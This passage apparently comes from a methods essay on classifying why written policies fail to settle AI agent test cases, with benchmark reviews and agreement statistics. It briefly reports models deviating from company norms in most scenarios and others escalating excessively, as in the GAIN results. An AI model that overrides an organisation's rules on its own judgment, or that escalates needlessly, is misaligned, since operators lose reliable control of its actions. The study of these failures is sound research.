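OpenAI's system rejected much of the training data, so GPT-4o trained on only four of the ten scenarios with yes/no answers and five with explanations. DiSorbo and colleagues checked whether the models had simply learned to refuse less, and found that their refusals followed the human pattern across milder and more serious violations. The result in the last column also has a drawback for a company, because a model that has learned from strangers to be flexible about a grocery budget will also be more flexible about other rules, including some the company wants it to apply strictly.

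*GAIN* (Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami, 2026) adds escalation to a superior as a third option. A model reads a business goal, a norm and a situation, then complies with the norm, deviates from it or escalates. The 200 basic scenarios come from hiring, customer support, advertising and finance. Each also has five variants with an added pressure, such as an executive's private instruction or a bonus for the employee, for a total of 1,200 scenarios. Seven people judged each scenario. Without added pressure, they chose to comply in 71.8% of cases and to deviate in 10.9%.

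The models, most of them from 2025, fell into three groups on the same basic scenarios. GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss complied about as often as people did. Gemma 3, Qwen-3 and Phi-4 deviated in 68% to 76% of cases, and GPT-4.1-mini escalated in 80%. GPT-5 became more cautious under pressure, escalating in 54% to 72% of cases, up from 31%. A personal bonus roughly doubled people's rate of deviation, to 20%, but GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss deviated in at most 4% of such cases. These three models did better than people here, since a bonus for the employee is no reason to think that a norm has failed.

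The goal in GAIN is the company's, not the norm's, so these results don't measure how well models recognise a defeated purpose. In the example that Kawarada and colleagues print, a company that wants long-term profit refuses to build custom features so that it treats all customers fairly. A large client threatens to leave unless it gets one. Refusing may cost the company money, but it still serves the norm's purpose of treating customers fairly. An annotator should label this case "governed", or "rule conflict" if the company's instructions make the profit goal binding as well.

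The people in the study hardly agreed on what to do, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.11 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Carelessly written scenarios are an unlikely explanation, because three other raters reached 0.78 when judging how realistic the scenarios were. Kawarada and colleagues conclude that the scenarios have no single correct answer. But participants said what they would do, and two people who disagree about that may still agree that a rule fails to serve its purpose.

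### Testing a case for defeated purpose

The test requires a statement of the rule's purpose written before the case existed, because an annotator who supplies the purpose after reading the case can choose one that gives the label they prefer.

1. Read the rules literally and test for silence, conflict and vague application. Go on only if the rules give a single answer.
2. Look up the purpose of the rule that gives this answer, in the policy, a handbook or a statement by the person responsible for the rule. If nobody wrote one down in advance, label the case "governed" and ask that person to state a purpose for future cases.
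3. Name a property of the case that the rule ignores. Because of this property, following the rule must fail to serve the purpose or must damage it, and making an exception must not damage it. Otherwise the case is governed.
4. If the case meets these conditions, the label is "defeated purpose". Record the rule, its purpose and the property, and note who, if anyone, may make exceptions.

The third step separates case E from one in which the customer found the shop shut on day 30 and came back on day 95. The closure is the same, but it explains only one day of the second customer's delay. She has had the kettle for about three months, and R4 is meant to prevent returns like hers.

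The result also depends on how broadly the shop states the purpose. If it had written that R4 exists "to protect the shop's income", refusing the customer in case E would serve the purpose, because the shop would keep her money. Almost any refusal would serve a purpose that broad. The person responsible should therefore state what this rule prevents or achieves, in terms that would not fit every other rule in the policy.

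Finally, the agent may not have seen the rule's purpose. If the purpose appears only in a manager's handbook, an agent that refuses the refund in case E without comment could at best have guessed it. The annotator should record whether the agent's instructions include the purpose, and testers can run the case with and without it. An agent that raises the problem only when it can read the purpose needs better instructions, but these alone may not fix an agent that never raises it.

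## Published label sets and what each one merges

Anne Gardner's *An Artificial Intelligence Approach to Legal Reasoning* (1987) describes a program that separated easy questions from hard ones in exam-style problems about offer and acceptance in contract law. A question could be hard because a legal rule used a term that no further rule defined, or because rules or past cases supported opposite answers. These two reasons correspond roughly to vague application and rule conflict. Three recent label sets divide cases differently, and each puts cases that need different repairs under one label.

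### Consensus, conflict and indifference

Companies train language models partly on human preferences, which they collect by having annotators pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how often a list of written principles would settle that choice without the annotator. For each principle, a judge decides whether the first response follows it better (+1), the second does (−1), or neither does (0). Each pair then falls into one of three classes based on these scores.

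- Consensus: at least one principle favours a response, and no principle favours the other one.
- Conflict: at least one principle favours each response.
- Indifference: every principle scores 0.

The paper's classes are Belnap's four values, with "only yes" and "only no" merged into consensus. In one of its examples of conflict, "Take an aspirin" is the more helpful reply to a medical question, but "See a doctor" better follows the principle of referring people to experts.

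Buyl and colleagues used 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that gathered principles from the public, and had GPT-4o judge each one separately. They applied the method to the test portions of two datasets that developers use to make models safer.

| Dataset | Pairs | Consensus | Conflict | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic), harmlessness part | 2,354 | 50.7% | 16.3% | 33.0% |
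| PKU-SafeRLHF | 16,422 | 39.1% | 13.5% | 47.4% |

The 21 principles left about half of the first dataset and three fifths of the second unsettled. Neither dataset comes with a complete list of the principles behind it, so the 21 are a stand-in, and a different list would give different shares. Buyl and colleagues expect that adding principles would reduce indifference but probably create more conflict, and that making principles more specific would do the reverse. The returns desk example shows the same tradeoff, since deleting R2 turned a conflict into a silence.

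The definitions assume an "oracle", a judge who can apply every principle perfectly. Buyl and colleagues admit that many principles are too vague for that and set the problem aside. They instructed GPT-4o to answer "NA" if neither response clearly followed the principle better or if the principle was irrelevant. A score of 0 can therefore mean that the principle has nothing to do with the case, that both responses follow it equally well, or that its wording is too vague to tell. Only the first of these resembles rule silence, and the second needs no repair.

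Vagueness can also end up in the other two classes, as case D shows. If R1 and R2 are the principles and "refund" and "refuse" are the two responses, a judge that counts the shoes as unused will find that R1 favours the refund and R2 is irrelevant, which is consensus. A judge that counts them as used will find consensus on refusing. One that can't decide will answer "NA" twice, which is indifference. The judge considers each principle separately, so it might also treat the shoes as unused under R1 and as used under R2, which produces a conflict.

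Something like this happened in one of the paper's examples. A user asks how to convince a friend that atheism is the way to go. GPT-4o found that the principle "Balance both sides" favoured a reply that brought up the good side of belief in God. The full principle covers only "controversial political issues", and it is debatable whether a conversation with a friend about religion is one. The pair of replies would count as a conflict even without this principle, because "avoid harm" favoured the same reply and "be helpful" favoured the other. But the record doesn't show that GPT-4o had to decide whether a borderline term applied.

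Buyl and colleagues also discarded judgements that changed when the two responses swapped places, 0.7% of cases in the first dataset and 3% in the second. This sensibly guards against a known bias in models, but it may also have removed some borderline cases, where a small change is most likely to alter the answer.

Razeghi, who builds on these results, says in one place that indifference means the principles fail to determine a unique preference, and in another that it means no principle is decisively relevant. The first description would fit case D and the second case B. A later passage lists conflict, indifference and borderline cases side by side, which suggests that two classes of unsettled case were not enough.

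Consensus has a different problem, because it contains both case A and case E. Buyl and colleagues hold that a consensus leaves the annotator nothing to decide, and they call it arbitrary to pick the other response. Human annotators picked the other response in 28.9% of consensus pairs in the first dataset and 14.4% in the second. Some were no doubt careless, but an annotator who refunded the kettle in case E would also count as arbitrary, since R4 favours refusal and no other rule favours the refund. GPT-4o, which determined the consensus, may also have been wrong about it. When Buyl and colleagues asked GPT-4o simply which response was better, it departed from the consensus in under 1% of pairs, but this isn't an independent check because the same model made both judgments.

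The conflict class takes no account of rankings. Two of the 21 principles contradict each other: one puts the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other puts individual liberty above collective welfare. A sentence ranking them would settle any case that depends only on those two, but the case would still count as a conflict, because the class is defined only by whether principles disagree. Buyl and colleagues do estimate a ranking from the annotators' choices. In the first dataset, rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty usually won, and helpfulness, obedience and free speech usually lost. But that ranking describes the annotators' choices and isn't part of the principles, so it can't turn a rule conflict into a governed case.

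### Loopholes in an airline policy

Cao's audit of τ²-bench begins with the text of the policy and puts four questions to each clause.

- Scope: is there anything in the clause about this situation?
- Boundary: does the clause still give an answer in unusual cases?
- Composition: is there only one way to combine it with the other clauses?
- Assumption: does it depend on something that the policy leaves unsaid?

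A clause that fails any of these tests is a candidate loophole, and Cao sorts the loopholes into five categories. The 17 loopholes in the audit are distributed as follows.

| Category | Definition | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope gap | No clause deals with the scenario | 4 | Cancelling and rebooking to get round a ban on changes |
| Silent on edge | A clause covers the topic but omits a boundary condition | 6 | Whether a change that costs nothing still needs a payment method |
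| Implicit precondition | A rule depends on a concept that the policy never defines | 4 | When "the last 24 hrs" begin |
| Compositional ambiguity | Each rule is clear, but not whether one may follow another | 3 | Upgrading a basic economy ticket and then changing the flight |
| Conflicting clauses | Two clear rules give contradictory guidance | 0 | None |

Some entries in the catalogue don't fit these definitions. The airline lets a customer cancel if "it is a business flight", which could mean a flight booked in business class or one that is in business class now, after an upgrade. Cao labels this a scope gap, which by definition requires that the policy not address the subject at all. But the cancellation rule does address it, and one of its terms has two meanings, so the kind label is vague application. Cao also labels the phrase "other reasons" for cancelling a scope gap, though the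 doubt is about which reasons qualify.

Judging by the catalogue's wording, at least eight of the 17 loopholes depend on what a word or phrase means. Two of these are under "scope gap", three under "silent on edge" and three under "implicit precondition". The definition of "implicit precondition" is the closest to vague application, but a company that looked only there for terms to define would miss five of the eight. It would also find a loophole that is closer to silence, where the policy requires customers to pay any difference in price but has no instruction for a customer who declines.

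The category for conflicts is empty because Cao excluded its only entry, the clause on insurance for health or weather reasons, after finding that the reference answer in the affected task was wrong on every reading. The entry was also an odd example of a conflict, since the doubt was about whether a single phrase limits who may cancel or only who gets a refund. The audit therefore has no evidence about what agents do when two clear rules conflict.

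A more basic limit is that none of the five categories records a dispute between the letter of a rule and its purpose. Cancelling and rebooking is an example. The policy forbids changes to basic economy flights, and it forbids changing the destination of any other reservation. Cao describes two readings, one by the letter of the rule, in which cancelling a ticket and buying a new one are separate actions with their own rules, and one by its spirit, in which the two together are the change that the airline forbids. "Scope gap" suggests that the airline forgot to regulate something, although it regulated both steps.

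An annotator could not use "defeated purpose" instead, because the airline has not written down what the ban is for. The airline would also have to settle two terms first. The list of conditions for cancelling might restrict cancellation itself or only the refund. In the clause about flights that a customer has already partly flown, "the flight" might mean the whole reservation or only the segment the customer wants to change. The label is vague application until the airline settles these terms. If the settled terms leave customers free to cancel, the question about purpose will remain.

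Cao then compared scores on the seven airline tasks affected by a loophole with scores on the other 43. Three models attempted each task four times.

| Model | Affected tasks | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.1% | 64.5% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 42.9% | 48.3% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 35.7% | 40.7% |
| Average | 37% | 51% |

Models were also less consistent on the affected tasks. The variance across a model's four attempts at a task averaged 0.110 on these tasks and 0.068 on the others. A variance of 0 means that all four attempts agreed, and 0.25 means that they split evenly. Cao argues that difficulty can't explain the lower scores, because the strongest model, GPT-5, should then have lost the least, but it lost the most.

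That is a reasonable argument, but it is based on seven tasks, and for two of the three models the difference is only about five points. Cao also confirmed loopholes only on tasks where at least one attempt had failed, which by itself lowers the average for the affected group.

Some of the failures had little to do with the policy. Of the twelve failed attempts at one task that depends on the delay-certificate clause, three (all by Kimi) ended in repeated tool errors. Mistral once read the clause leniently and then paid $50 for one passenger instead of $150 for three. GPT-5 once read it strictly, changed the customer's flights to satisfy it, and issued the correct $150, but failed because the reference answer doesn't include a flight change. The models therefore agreed less about the clause than a score of 0 out of 12 suggests.

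Cao thinks the retail loopholes did no harm because the retail software enforces more of its policy. It makes 32 validation checks, while the airline software makes 18. The airline policy includes a warning that the system doesn't check whether a customer may cancel. But the retail policy is also simpler, and Cao acknowledges that comparing two policies can't separate these causes.

### Gaps between the written and the required policy

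Choi and colleagues define a policy gap as a disagreement between the written policy and what the organisation really requires, and distinguish three types.

- Ambiguous scope: the agent treats a list as complete when the organisation meant it as a set of examples. Their case is the insurance for "health or weather reasons".
- Under-specified exception: a general prohibition leaves out a valid exception. Their case is the customer who can't exchange a broken chair for an identical one.
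- Logical contradiction: the policy makes one thing depend on another when the two should be independent. Their case is the certificate for a delay, which the policy ties to the customer's wish to change or cancel.

In all three types, Choi and colleagues assume that the text gives one answer and the organisation wants another. In the third type, the rule contradicts the airline's real requirement rather than a second rule, so it is not a rule conflict, despite its name.

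Under the formal definition, a written policy always returns either "permit" or "deny". It can't return no answer (case B), both answers (case C), or an answer that depends on the meaning of "used" (case D). Anyone who applies the definition to those cases has to choose an answer first, which hides why the rules didn't provide one.

Choi and colleagues looked for gaps in tasks that four leading models consistently failed, which biased their sample in the same direction. This method favours clauses that every model interprets the same way, contrary to the reference answer. It is less likely to find a vague clause that one model interprets strictly and another leniently.

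The broken chair shows how Choi and colleagues' approach differs from Cao's. Cao also considered the exchange of identical items but set it aside because the text was clear, or at least not genuinely ambiguous. Choi and colleagues made it one of their four gaps. They agree with Cao about what the clause means but disagree about whether a clear clause with a bad result is a defect. A separate label for defeated purposes would let both record what they found. However, the evidence that the result is bad comes from a reference answer, and the test for a defeated purpose requires a purpose written down beforehand.

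Choi and colleagues wrote a clarification for each gap and built 30 new tasks around the four gaps. Gemini 3 Pro passed 66% of the original airline tasks but only 1% of the new ones, where following the written policy leads to failure. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 30% of the new ones. Gemini passed 90% of the new tasks with the human-written clarifications and 74% with PolicyBank, a memory in which a second model revises the rules after feedback on each task. The low starting scores are weak evidence of how competent the models are, since a model that followed the policy to the letter would also score low.

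A clarification can also replace a clear rule with a vague one. "Health or weather reasons" is fairly definite, but the clarification extends the insurance to "legitimate unforeseen circumstances". In one of the new tasks, a customer cancels because of a "change of plans", which may or may not count as unforeseen. A longer version of the clarification in the same paper accepts any reason the customer states. PolicyBank's revising model had the same problem. After feedback on one task, it broadened the rule. The broader rule then allowed an ineligible voluntary cancellation in another task, so the model had to add a distinction between unforeseen and voluntary reasons.

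The instructions for that revising model contain a second list, which has five patterns of gap instead of three. One of them, "ambiguous phrasing", is close to vague application and has no counterpart among the three types. Another, "policy-expectation conflict", has as its example an insurance clause that restricts cancellation to specific reasons. Elsewhere, the paper uses the same clause to illustrate "ambiguous scope".

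### The same tasks under different labels

When Sierra announced *𝜏³-Bench*, the successor to τ²-bench, it mentioned fixes for incorrect expected actions and ambiguities in the older tasks. The fixes changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks by Cao's count, including all seven that loopholes affect. Each fix came with a category, so a task can now have up to three published labels.

| What the customer wants | Cao | τ³-bench | Choi and colleagues |
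|---|---|---|---|
| To complain about a delay (two tasks) | Silent on edge | Incorrect action | Logical contradiction |
| To complain about a delay in business class | Silent on edge | Ambiguous user instructions | Not included |
| A new destination for a basic economy flight | Scope gap | Policy loophole | Not included |
| To fly to JFK instead of LaGuardia | Scope gap | Policy loophole | Under-specified exception |
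| A different flight on a basic economy ticket (two tasks) | Compositional ambiguity | Policy loophole | Not included |

The labels "incorrect action" and "ambiguous user instructions" locate the fault in the test case. Someone following these labels would correct the answer sheet or the customer's script and leave the policy unchanged, as the maintainers did. "Policy loophole" locates the fault in the policy, but it is as coarse as "uncovered" and doesn't specify what to write in the policy.

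The certificate tasks have received the most verdicts. The original reference answer includes a certificate for a customer who hasn't changed or cancelled anything. *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, Princeton's shortened version of the test, excludes tasks whose answer keys include certificates without the required preconditions, so it treats the strict reading as the plain meaning of the policy. The τ³-bench maintainers agreed and removed the certificate from the reference answers. Cao finds both readings defensible, while Choi and colleagues find the policy too strict and the original answer right.

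The last two revisions led to opposite tests of the same situation. In one τ³-bench task, the customer complains about a delay and will never change or cancel, and the reference answer contains no certificate. In a task that Choi and colleagues built from the same original, the customer also complains and declines to change or cancel, but the agent must pay $50. An agent could pass both only if it received different policies. A tester who wanted to combine the two sets would not learn this from the labels "incorrect action" and "logical contradiction". They would learn it from a label such as "vague application: 'after changing or cancelling'; certificate or no certificate", because it includes the choice that each team made.

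The customer has a ticket from Detroit to LaGuardia but wants to fly to JFK, which also serves New York. The policy forbids changing the destination. Cao sees the open question as whether the customer may cancel and rebook, which τ³-bench now gives as the correct answer. Choi and colleagues think the ban lacks an exception for airports that serve the same metropolitan area. The word "destination" could also be ambiguous, since it may mean the airport or the city. If it means the city, the customer isn't changing her destination and needs neither an exception nor a workaround. In their clarification, Choi and colleagues tell the agent that it may treat such a change as a "same-destination modification", which comes close to defining the term.

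### The returns desk under three label sets

The mapping below applies these papers' definitions to cases A to E at the returns desk, treating R1 to R4 as the principles or the written policy. None of the papers classified these cases. For Choi and colleagues' types, the mapping assumes that the shop would want to pay the refund in cases A and E.

| Case | Kind label | Buyl and colleagues | Cao | Choi and colleagues |
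|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: unused kettle, day 10 | Governed case | Consensus | No loophole | No gap |
| B: post an item to a friend | Rule silence | Indifference | Scope gap | No type fits |
| C: used, defective kettle, day 10 | Rule conflict | Conflict | Conflicting clauses | No type fits |
| D: shoes worn for one evening, day 10 | Vague application | Consensus, conflict or indifference | Implicit precondition or silent on edge | Ambiguous scope, loosely |
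| E: unused kettle, day 31, shop shut on day 30 | Defeated purpose | Consensus | No loophole or silent on edge | Under-specified exception |

Two entries in Cao's column are uncertain because the categories overlap. Case D could be an undefined concept, because the policy never defines "used", or a missing boundary condition, because R1 and R2 don't cover the shoes. In case E, R4 is as clear as the rule about exchanging chairs, which Cao did not count as a loophole. But R4's deadline makes no provision for days when the shop is shut, which looks much like a gap Cao did count, where a payment rule makes no provision for a price difference of zero.

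Testers can't combine results from these papers just by renaming labels. Translating "indifference" as silence would bring in some borderline cases and many pairs in which both responses are acceptable. Translating "logical contradiction" as conflict would bring in no rule conflicts. Testers would have to relabel each case by checking it against its rules.

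## How annotators assign the labels and how far they agree

Relabelling cases against their rules only helps if different people assign the same labels. The proposed procedure below combines the tests for silence, conflict, vague application and defeated purpose into one sequence. Nobody has yet measured how well annotators agree when they follow it.

1. Write down a single question about the case, such as "Must the desk refund the kettle?" If one more fact would settle it, add the fact to the description, or use the label "missing fact" and stop.
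2. List every rule that might apply, from every document that binds the agent. Include ranking rules and closure rules.
3. Mark each term that may or may not fit the facts, and write down the definitions that a competent reader could accept.
4. Work out the answer set under each definition.
5. Apply any ranking rule or closure rule to each answer set, then compare the results. If every set is empty, the label is "rule silence". If every set contains a conflict, it is "rule conflict". If the results differ and at least one definition settles the case, it is "vague application". If some sets are empty and the rest contain a conflict, use both of those labels.
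6. If every set contains the same single answer, look up the purpose of the rule behind it. The label is "defeated purpose" or "governed case".

*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of tests in which a model applies a written policy, shows why the first two steps matter. In one test, ConditionalQA, two items share a policy and a scenario but have different questions, and the question can rule out an answer that looks plausible from the policy alone. Another test, adapted from the legal dataset SARA, keeps the original answers but shows only selected snippets of the policy. An annotator who reads only the snippets may find no rule for a case that the full text settles.

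With each label, annotators should record the rule or word responsible and the smallest amendment that would settle the case, which is the one that changes the answer in the fewest other cases. For case C, the used, defective kettle on day 10, an annotator might write: "Rule conflict: R2 and R3. Add: R3 takes priority over R2." Deleting R2 would also settle the case, but it would leave ordinary used items without a rule.

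The amendment makes a label easier to check. If someone wrongly labels case C "vague application", a colleague can ask which definition of "used" would settle it, and no sensible definition would. This check works only if the type of amendment must match the label: a new rule for silence, a ranking for conflict, a definition for vague application and an exception for defeated purpose. Otherwise an annotator could write "Refund this customer whatever the other rules say", which would settle any case and support any label.

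### Where the order changes the label

Applying a closure rule too early can hide a vague term. Suppose the shop has replaced R2 with "Refuse any request that these rules do not cover", and a customer returns the shoes from case D, which she wore indoors for one evening. The label is "vague application", because the answer depends on what "used" means. If it means worn outdoors, the shoes are unused and R1 requires a refund. The closure rule applies only if "used" means worn at all. An annotator who starts with the closure rule might miss this, reason that the desk must refuse because no rule clearly covers the shoes, and label the case "governed".

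An annotator who looks for doubtful terms before missing facts can make the opposite mistake and attribute the problem to the word "used" when the description omits whether anyone wore the shoes.

Annotators consider a rule's purpose last. This is because an annotator who reads the purpose of R4 into its wording will label case E, in which the kettle is returned a day late, "rule silence" instead of "defeated purpose".

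### Worn for one evening and defective

A customer wore a pair of shoes indoors for one evening, and a heel came off. She returns them on day 10.

The description needs another fact, because she may have broken the heel herself. If it said that the manufacturer had glued the heel badly, the shoes would plainly be defective. R1, R2 and R3 might then apply, but R4 wouldn't, because she is on time. The only doubtful term is "used". If "used" means worn outdoors, the rules require a refund, but if it means worn at all, R2 and R3 conflict. There is no ranking or closure rule to apply. Because only one definition settles the case, the label is "vague application".

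An annotator might object that the real problem is the clash between R2 and R3. The table shows what different amendments would achieve.

| Amendment | If "used" means worn outdoors | If "used" means worn at all | Settled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Refund | Conflict | No |
| Define "used" as worn outdoors | Refund | Ruled out | Yes |
| Define "used" as worn at all | Ruled out | Conflict | No |
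| Rank R3 above R2 | Refund | Refund | Yes |
| Rank R2 above R3 | Refund | No refund | No |

The shop could settle this case with either the right definition of "used" or the right ranking of its rules alone, so the amendments don't decide between the two labels. "Vague application" is preferable because R2 and R3 conflict over these shoes only if the shoes are used, and no ranking of the rules clarifies what "used" means.

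If the shop had already ranked R3 above R2, the case would be governed, because the customer would get a refund under either definition. An annotator who stopped at step 3 after finding a doubtful word would miss this.

### Several labels for one case

The shop also needs to know that defining "used" as worn at all would make R2 and R3 conflict, so the record can have two labels: "Vague application: 'used'. If worn at all counts as used: rule conflict, R2 and R3." The decisive label describes the current rules, and the further label describes a problem that would remain after one possible repair.

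The same convention works for other combinations. Suppose a customer returns a used, defective kettle on day 31 because the shop was shut on day 30. R2 and R4 both forbid a refund, so the rules give a single answer, but applying R4 doesn't serve its purpose. If the shop adds an exception for days when it is shut, the return counts as on time. R3 then requires a refund, while R2 still forbids one. The decisive label is "defeated purpose" and the further label is "rule conflict". The shop needs two amendments.

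Each request in a task should get its own record. In one of the return tasks by Borkakoty and colleagues, a customer wants to send back headphones tested for two hours, a wall adapter used once and an unopened laptop cover. Only the headphones and the adapter raise any doubt about "unused condition", so one label for the whole task would be wrong for the cover.

The tasks have an average of 2.95 types of ambiguity each, one of which is marked as primary. Vagueness occurs in 85% of tasks and is primary in 30%. A text-matching program chose the primary type by finding the closest match in wording between the task's issues and a list of known ambiguities, so the primary type isn't necessarily the one that affects the outcome.

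### Measuring agreement with kappa

Suppose two annotators label 100 test cases, none of which involves a defeated purpose. Each marks 55 cases as governed and assigns 15 to each of the three uncovered kinds. They agree that 52 cases are governed and that 42 are uncovered, but they choose the same kind for only 18 of those 42.

The share of cases on which they agree is too generous a measure, because two people who labelled at random would sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

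κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

For the coarse label, the annotators agree on 94 cases, so p_o is 0.94. By chance, they would both say "governed" in 0.55 × 0.55 of cases and "uncovered" in 0.45 × 0.45, so p_e is 0.505. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.505) / 0.495, or about 0.88. The other rows of the table use the same formula. The last row assumes each annotator uses each kind 14 times within the 42 cases.

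| What the annotators compare | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governed or uncovered, 100 cases | 0.94 | 0.505 | 0.88 |
| All four labels, 100 cases | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Kind only, 42 cases | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.14 |

If a team published only the 0.88, its labels would seem reliable, even though its annotators hardly agree on why a case is uncovered. The 0.52 also overstates that agreement, because the 52 governed cases raise it.

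Kappa doesn't show which labels the annotators confuse, either. The following counts produce all three values.

| | B: governed | B: silence | B: conflict | B: vague application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: governed | 52 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A: silence | 1 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| A: conflict | 1 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| A: vague application | 1 | 12 | 0 | 2 |

These annotators recognise conflicts between rules almost perfectly, but they can't tell cases where the rules are silent from cases where a rule applies only vaguely. If their 24 disagreements about kind had been spread evenly over the three kinds, every kappa would be the same, but the whole annotation guide would need work instead of just the boundary between those two kinds. Teams should therefore publish the disagreement counts along with kappa.

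### Labelling defects in a health regulation

In *Identifying and Classifying Ambiguity for Regulatory Requirements*, Massey, Rutledge and colleagues (2014) gave 17 graduate students on a privacy course 50 minutes to find ambiguities in a real US regulation on software for health records. The text had 23 paragraphs and 104 lines. Nine participants described themselves as technologists, and the study grouped the other eight, whose interests were in business or law, as "policy analysts". The table shows how many ambiguities of each type the average participant found.

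| Type | Definition | Technologists | Policy analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | A word or phrase has several valid meanings | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| Syntactic | The grammar allows several readings | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Semantic | The sentence has several readings in its context | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Vagueness | The statement has borderline cases | 8.6 | 11.3 |
| Incompleteness | The sentence gives too little detail | 11.4 | 6.3 |
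| Referential | It is unclear what a word refers to | 7.3 | 5.8 |

Participants found 33.47 ambiguities on average and put 97.5% of them under one of the six types instead of "other", but this doesn't show that they chose the same type. Agreement by type was 0.316 on the intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement. That figure may overstate agreement because it compares how many ambiguities participants found. Two participants who each marked one vague term in a paragraph would count as agreeing even if they had marked different words.

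Participants agreed much less on whether a paragraph was unambiguous, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) of 0.0446. All of them found one particular paragraph ambiguous and all but one found a second ambiguous, but they agreed little about the other 21. Even the coarse judgement was unreliable in this study, unlike in the constructed example.

The participants also judged whether engineers should be able to build software that complies with each paragraph. They said yes 216 times and no 83 times, with a kappa of 0.0052. Random answers in those proportions would agree about 60% of the time, and the participants agreed hardly more often than that. In 48% of the "yes" judgements, the participant had also marked an unintended ambiguity in the paragraph. Many of them evidently thought that engineers could build compliant software from an ambiguous paragraph.

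Massey and colleagues describe vagueness and incompleteness as similar, overlapping types. One paragraph requires software to end a session "after a predetermined time of inactivity". They thought the phrase was incomplete, because the text gives no purpose from which to work out a suitable time, or perhaps vague, because "after" could mean immediately or some time later. One participant instead found a lexical ambiguity, because "time" can also mean a time of day, in which case the software would log everyone off at closing time.

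The kind labels avoid part of this overlap, because a rule that applies but leaves a term undefined counts as vague application whether the term is called vague or incomplete. But annotators could still confuse vague application with silence. For example, another paragraph says that "certain users" must be able to adjust warnings about drug interactions. If a nurse asks to adjust one, an annotator might say that "certain users" is unclear, or that no rule deals with nurses. Step 2 supports labelling this as vague application, because there is a rule that might apply to her.

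The six types describe only wording. None covers clashes between rules or cases where following a rule would defeat its purpose, so the study can't show how reliably people would recognise either.

Two follow-up studies used the same types. For *A Strategy for Addressing Ambiguity in Regulatory Requirements* (2015), Massey, Rutledge and colleagues asked 48 participants to explain their classifications. They identified 373 ambiguities and classified 99.1% of them with the six types. Participants could consistently identify words they thought ambiguous, but they couldn't agree on why an ambiguity belonged to a particular type.

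In *Modeling, Analyzing and Communicating Regulatory Ambiguity*, Kempe, Semsar and colleagues (2024) had 11 graduate students with a background in software analyse the EU's "right to erasure", first alone and then in three groups. For each ambiguity, students recorded the words, the type, an explanation, the severity and whether it seemed intentional. One student reported choosing a different type on rereading the same sentence. Two groups produced a joint analysis by discussing the ambiguities one at a time. The third started this method later, had technical problems and ran out of time.

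Agreement after discussion doesn't show that the same students would give the next article matching labels. For her dissertation, *Regulatory Compliance within the Software Industry*, Kempe (2024) also presented the method to a focus group of auditors. This tested whether the records are useful to an outsider. They could be useful even if another team would have chosen different types.

### Whether an answer key is possible

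Massey and colleagues did not compare their participants' answers with an expert's, although they had done so in earlier work on whether software requirements comply with the law. They argue that no correct answer exists for ambiguity because it depends on the reader, and an expert can't prove that a statement is clear to someone who finds it ambiguous.

The argument is somewhat persuasive for borderline terms. Disagreement among competent readers is the best evidence that shoes worn for one evening are a borderline case of "used", and an expert who insists that they are plainly used is just another reader. But an answer key can record this disagreement by listing the definitions that competent readers accept and the answer under each.

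The view is too strong for the other labels. If the shop has ranked R3 above R2 and an annotator still labels case C "rule conflict", a colleague can show that the label is wrong by pointing to the ranking. Testers can also design a case so that its correct label is known in advance. For example, if they delete R2, no rule covers a used kettle without defects on day 10.

Massey and colleagues had studied the regulation many times, yet their participants found subtle ambiguities the researchers had missed. This is a good reason not to treat one expert's list as complete, but a list can grow as people propose new readings and others check them. A checker could reasonably reject the reading that everyone is logged off at closing time, because "time of inactivity" fits a duration much better than an hour of the day.

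If disagreement alone defined ambiguity, raters' mistakes would count as ambiguity too. For example, if a third of the raters overlooked the sentence that ranks R3 above R2, the score that Dong and colleagues calculate from the raters' answers would rise, even though the text would be just as clear.

Testers can sometimes show that an answer key is faulty without knowing the right answers. PolicyGuardBench gives a model a policy and a summary of an agent's actions, and asks whether the agent broke the policy. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* audited the benchmark's combined training and test data and found 279 groups of identical inputs with conflicting answers, 780 items in all. Anyone who answers identical inputs consistently will get at least one item in each group wrong. In the test data, the problem affects only 143 of 11,545 items. The audit doesn't establish which answers are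 correct, because somebody may have labelled an item wrongly or the summaries may have left out a detail that distinguished the original cases. If a detail was left out, the right label is "missing fact".

### Ways to improve agreement

Annotators seem to agree more when they use a decision chart, which breaks the choice of label into a series of questions. For *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (2023), Thalken, Stiglitz and colleagues had four law students classify paragraphs from US Supreme Court opinions. "Formal" reasoning applies a rule mechanically, "grand" reasoning takes social and political considerations into account, and "none" covers everything else. The students measured their agreement every week, and it rose after the team introduced a decision chart before the fifth week. The reported Krippendorff's alpha is 0.63.

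The chart may not be the only reason agreement improved. The students were also gaining practice, discussing their disagreements and revising the definitions, and no comparison group worked without a chart. Alpha was 0.63 after weeks of training, so annotators who label test cases with little training may agree less.

Annotators probably also need worked examples. Thalken and colleagues tried their instructions on GPT-4, now an old model. Its macro F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.22 with the definitions alone, 0.34 with steps from the chart and 0.45 with examples.

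The students could add "low confidence" to any label, and they did for 101 of 2,748 paragraphs. The team discussed each of these and took a majority vote, and the training data contain only the winning label. This would be risky for coverage labels. If five annotators voted on whether the desk must refund the shoes in case D, and three said no because they counted the shoes as used, the case would enter the test as governed. The test would then have no record of the disagreement that made it a case of vague application. Annotators should vote on why the rules do or don't settle a case, not on the outcome.

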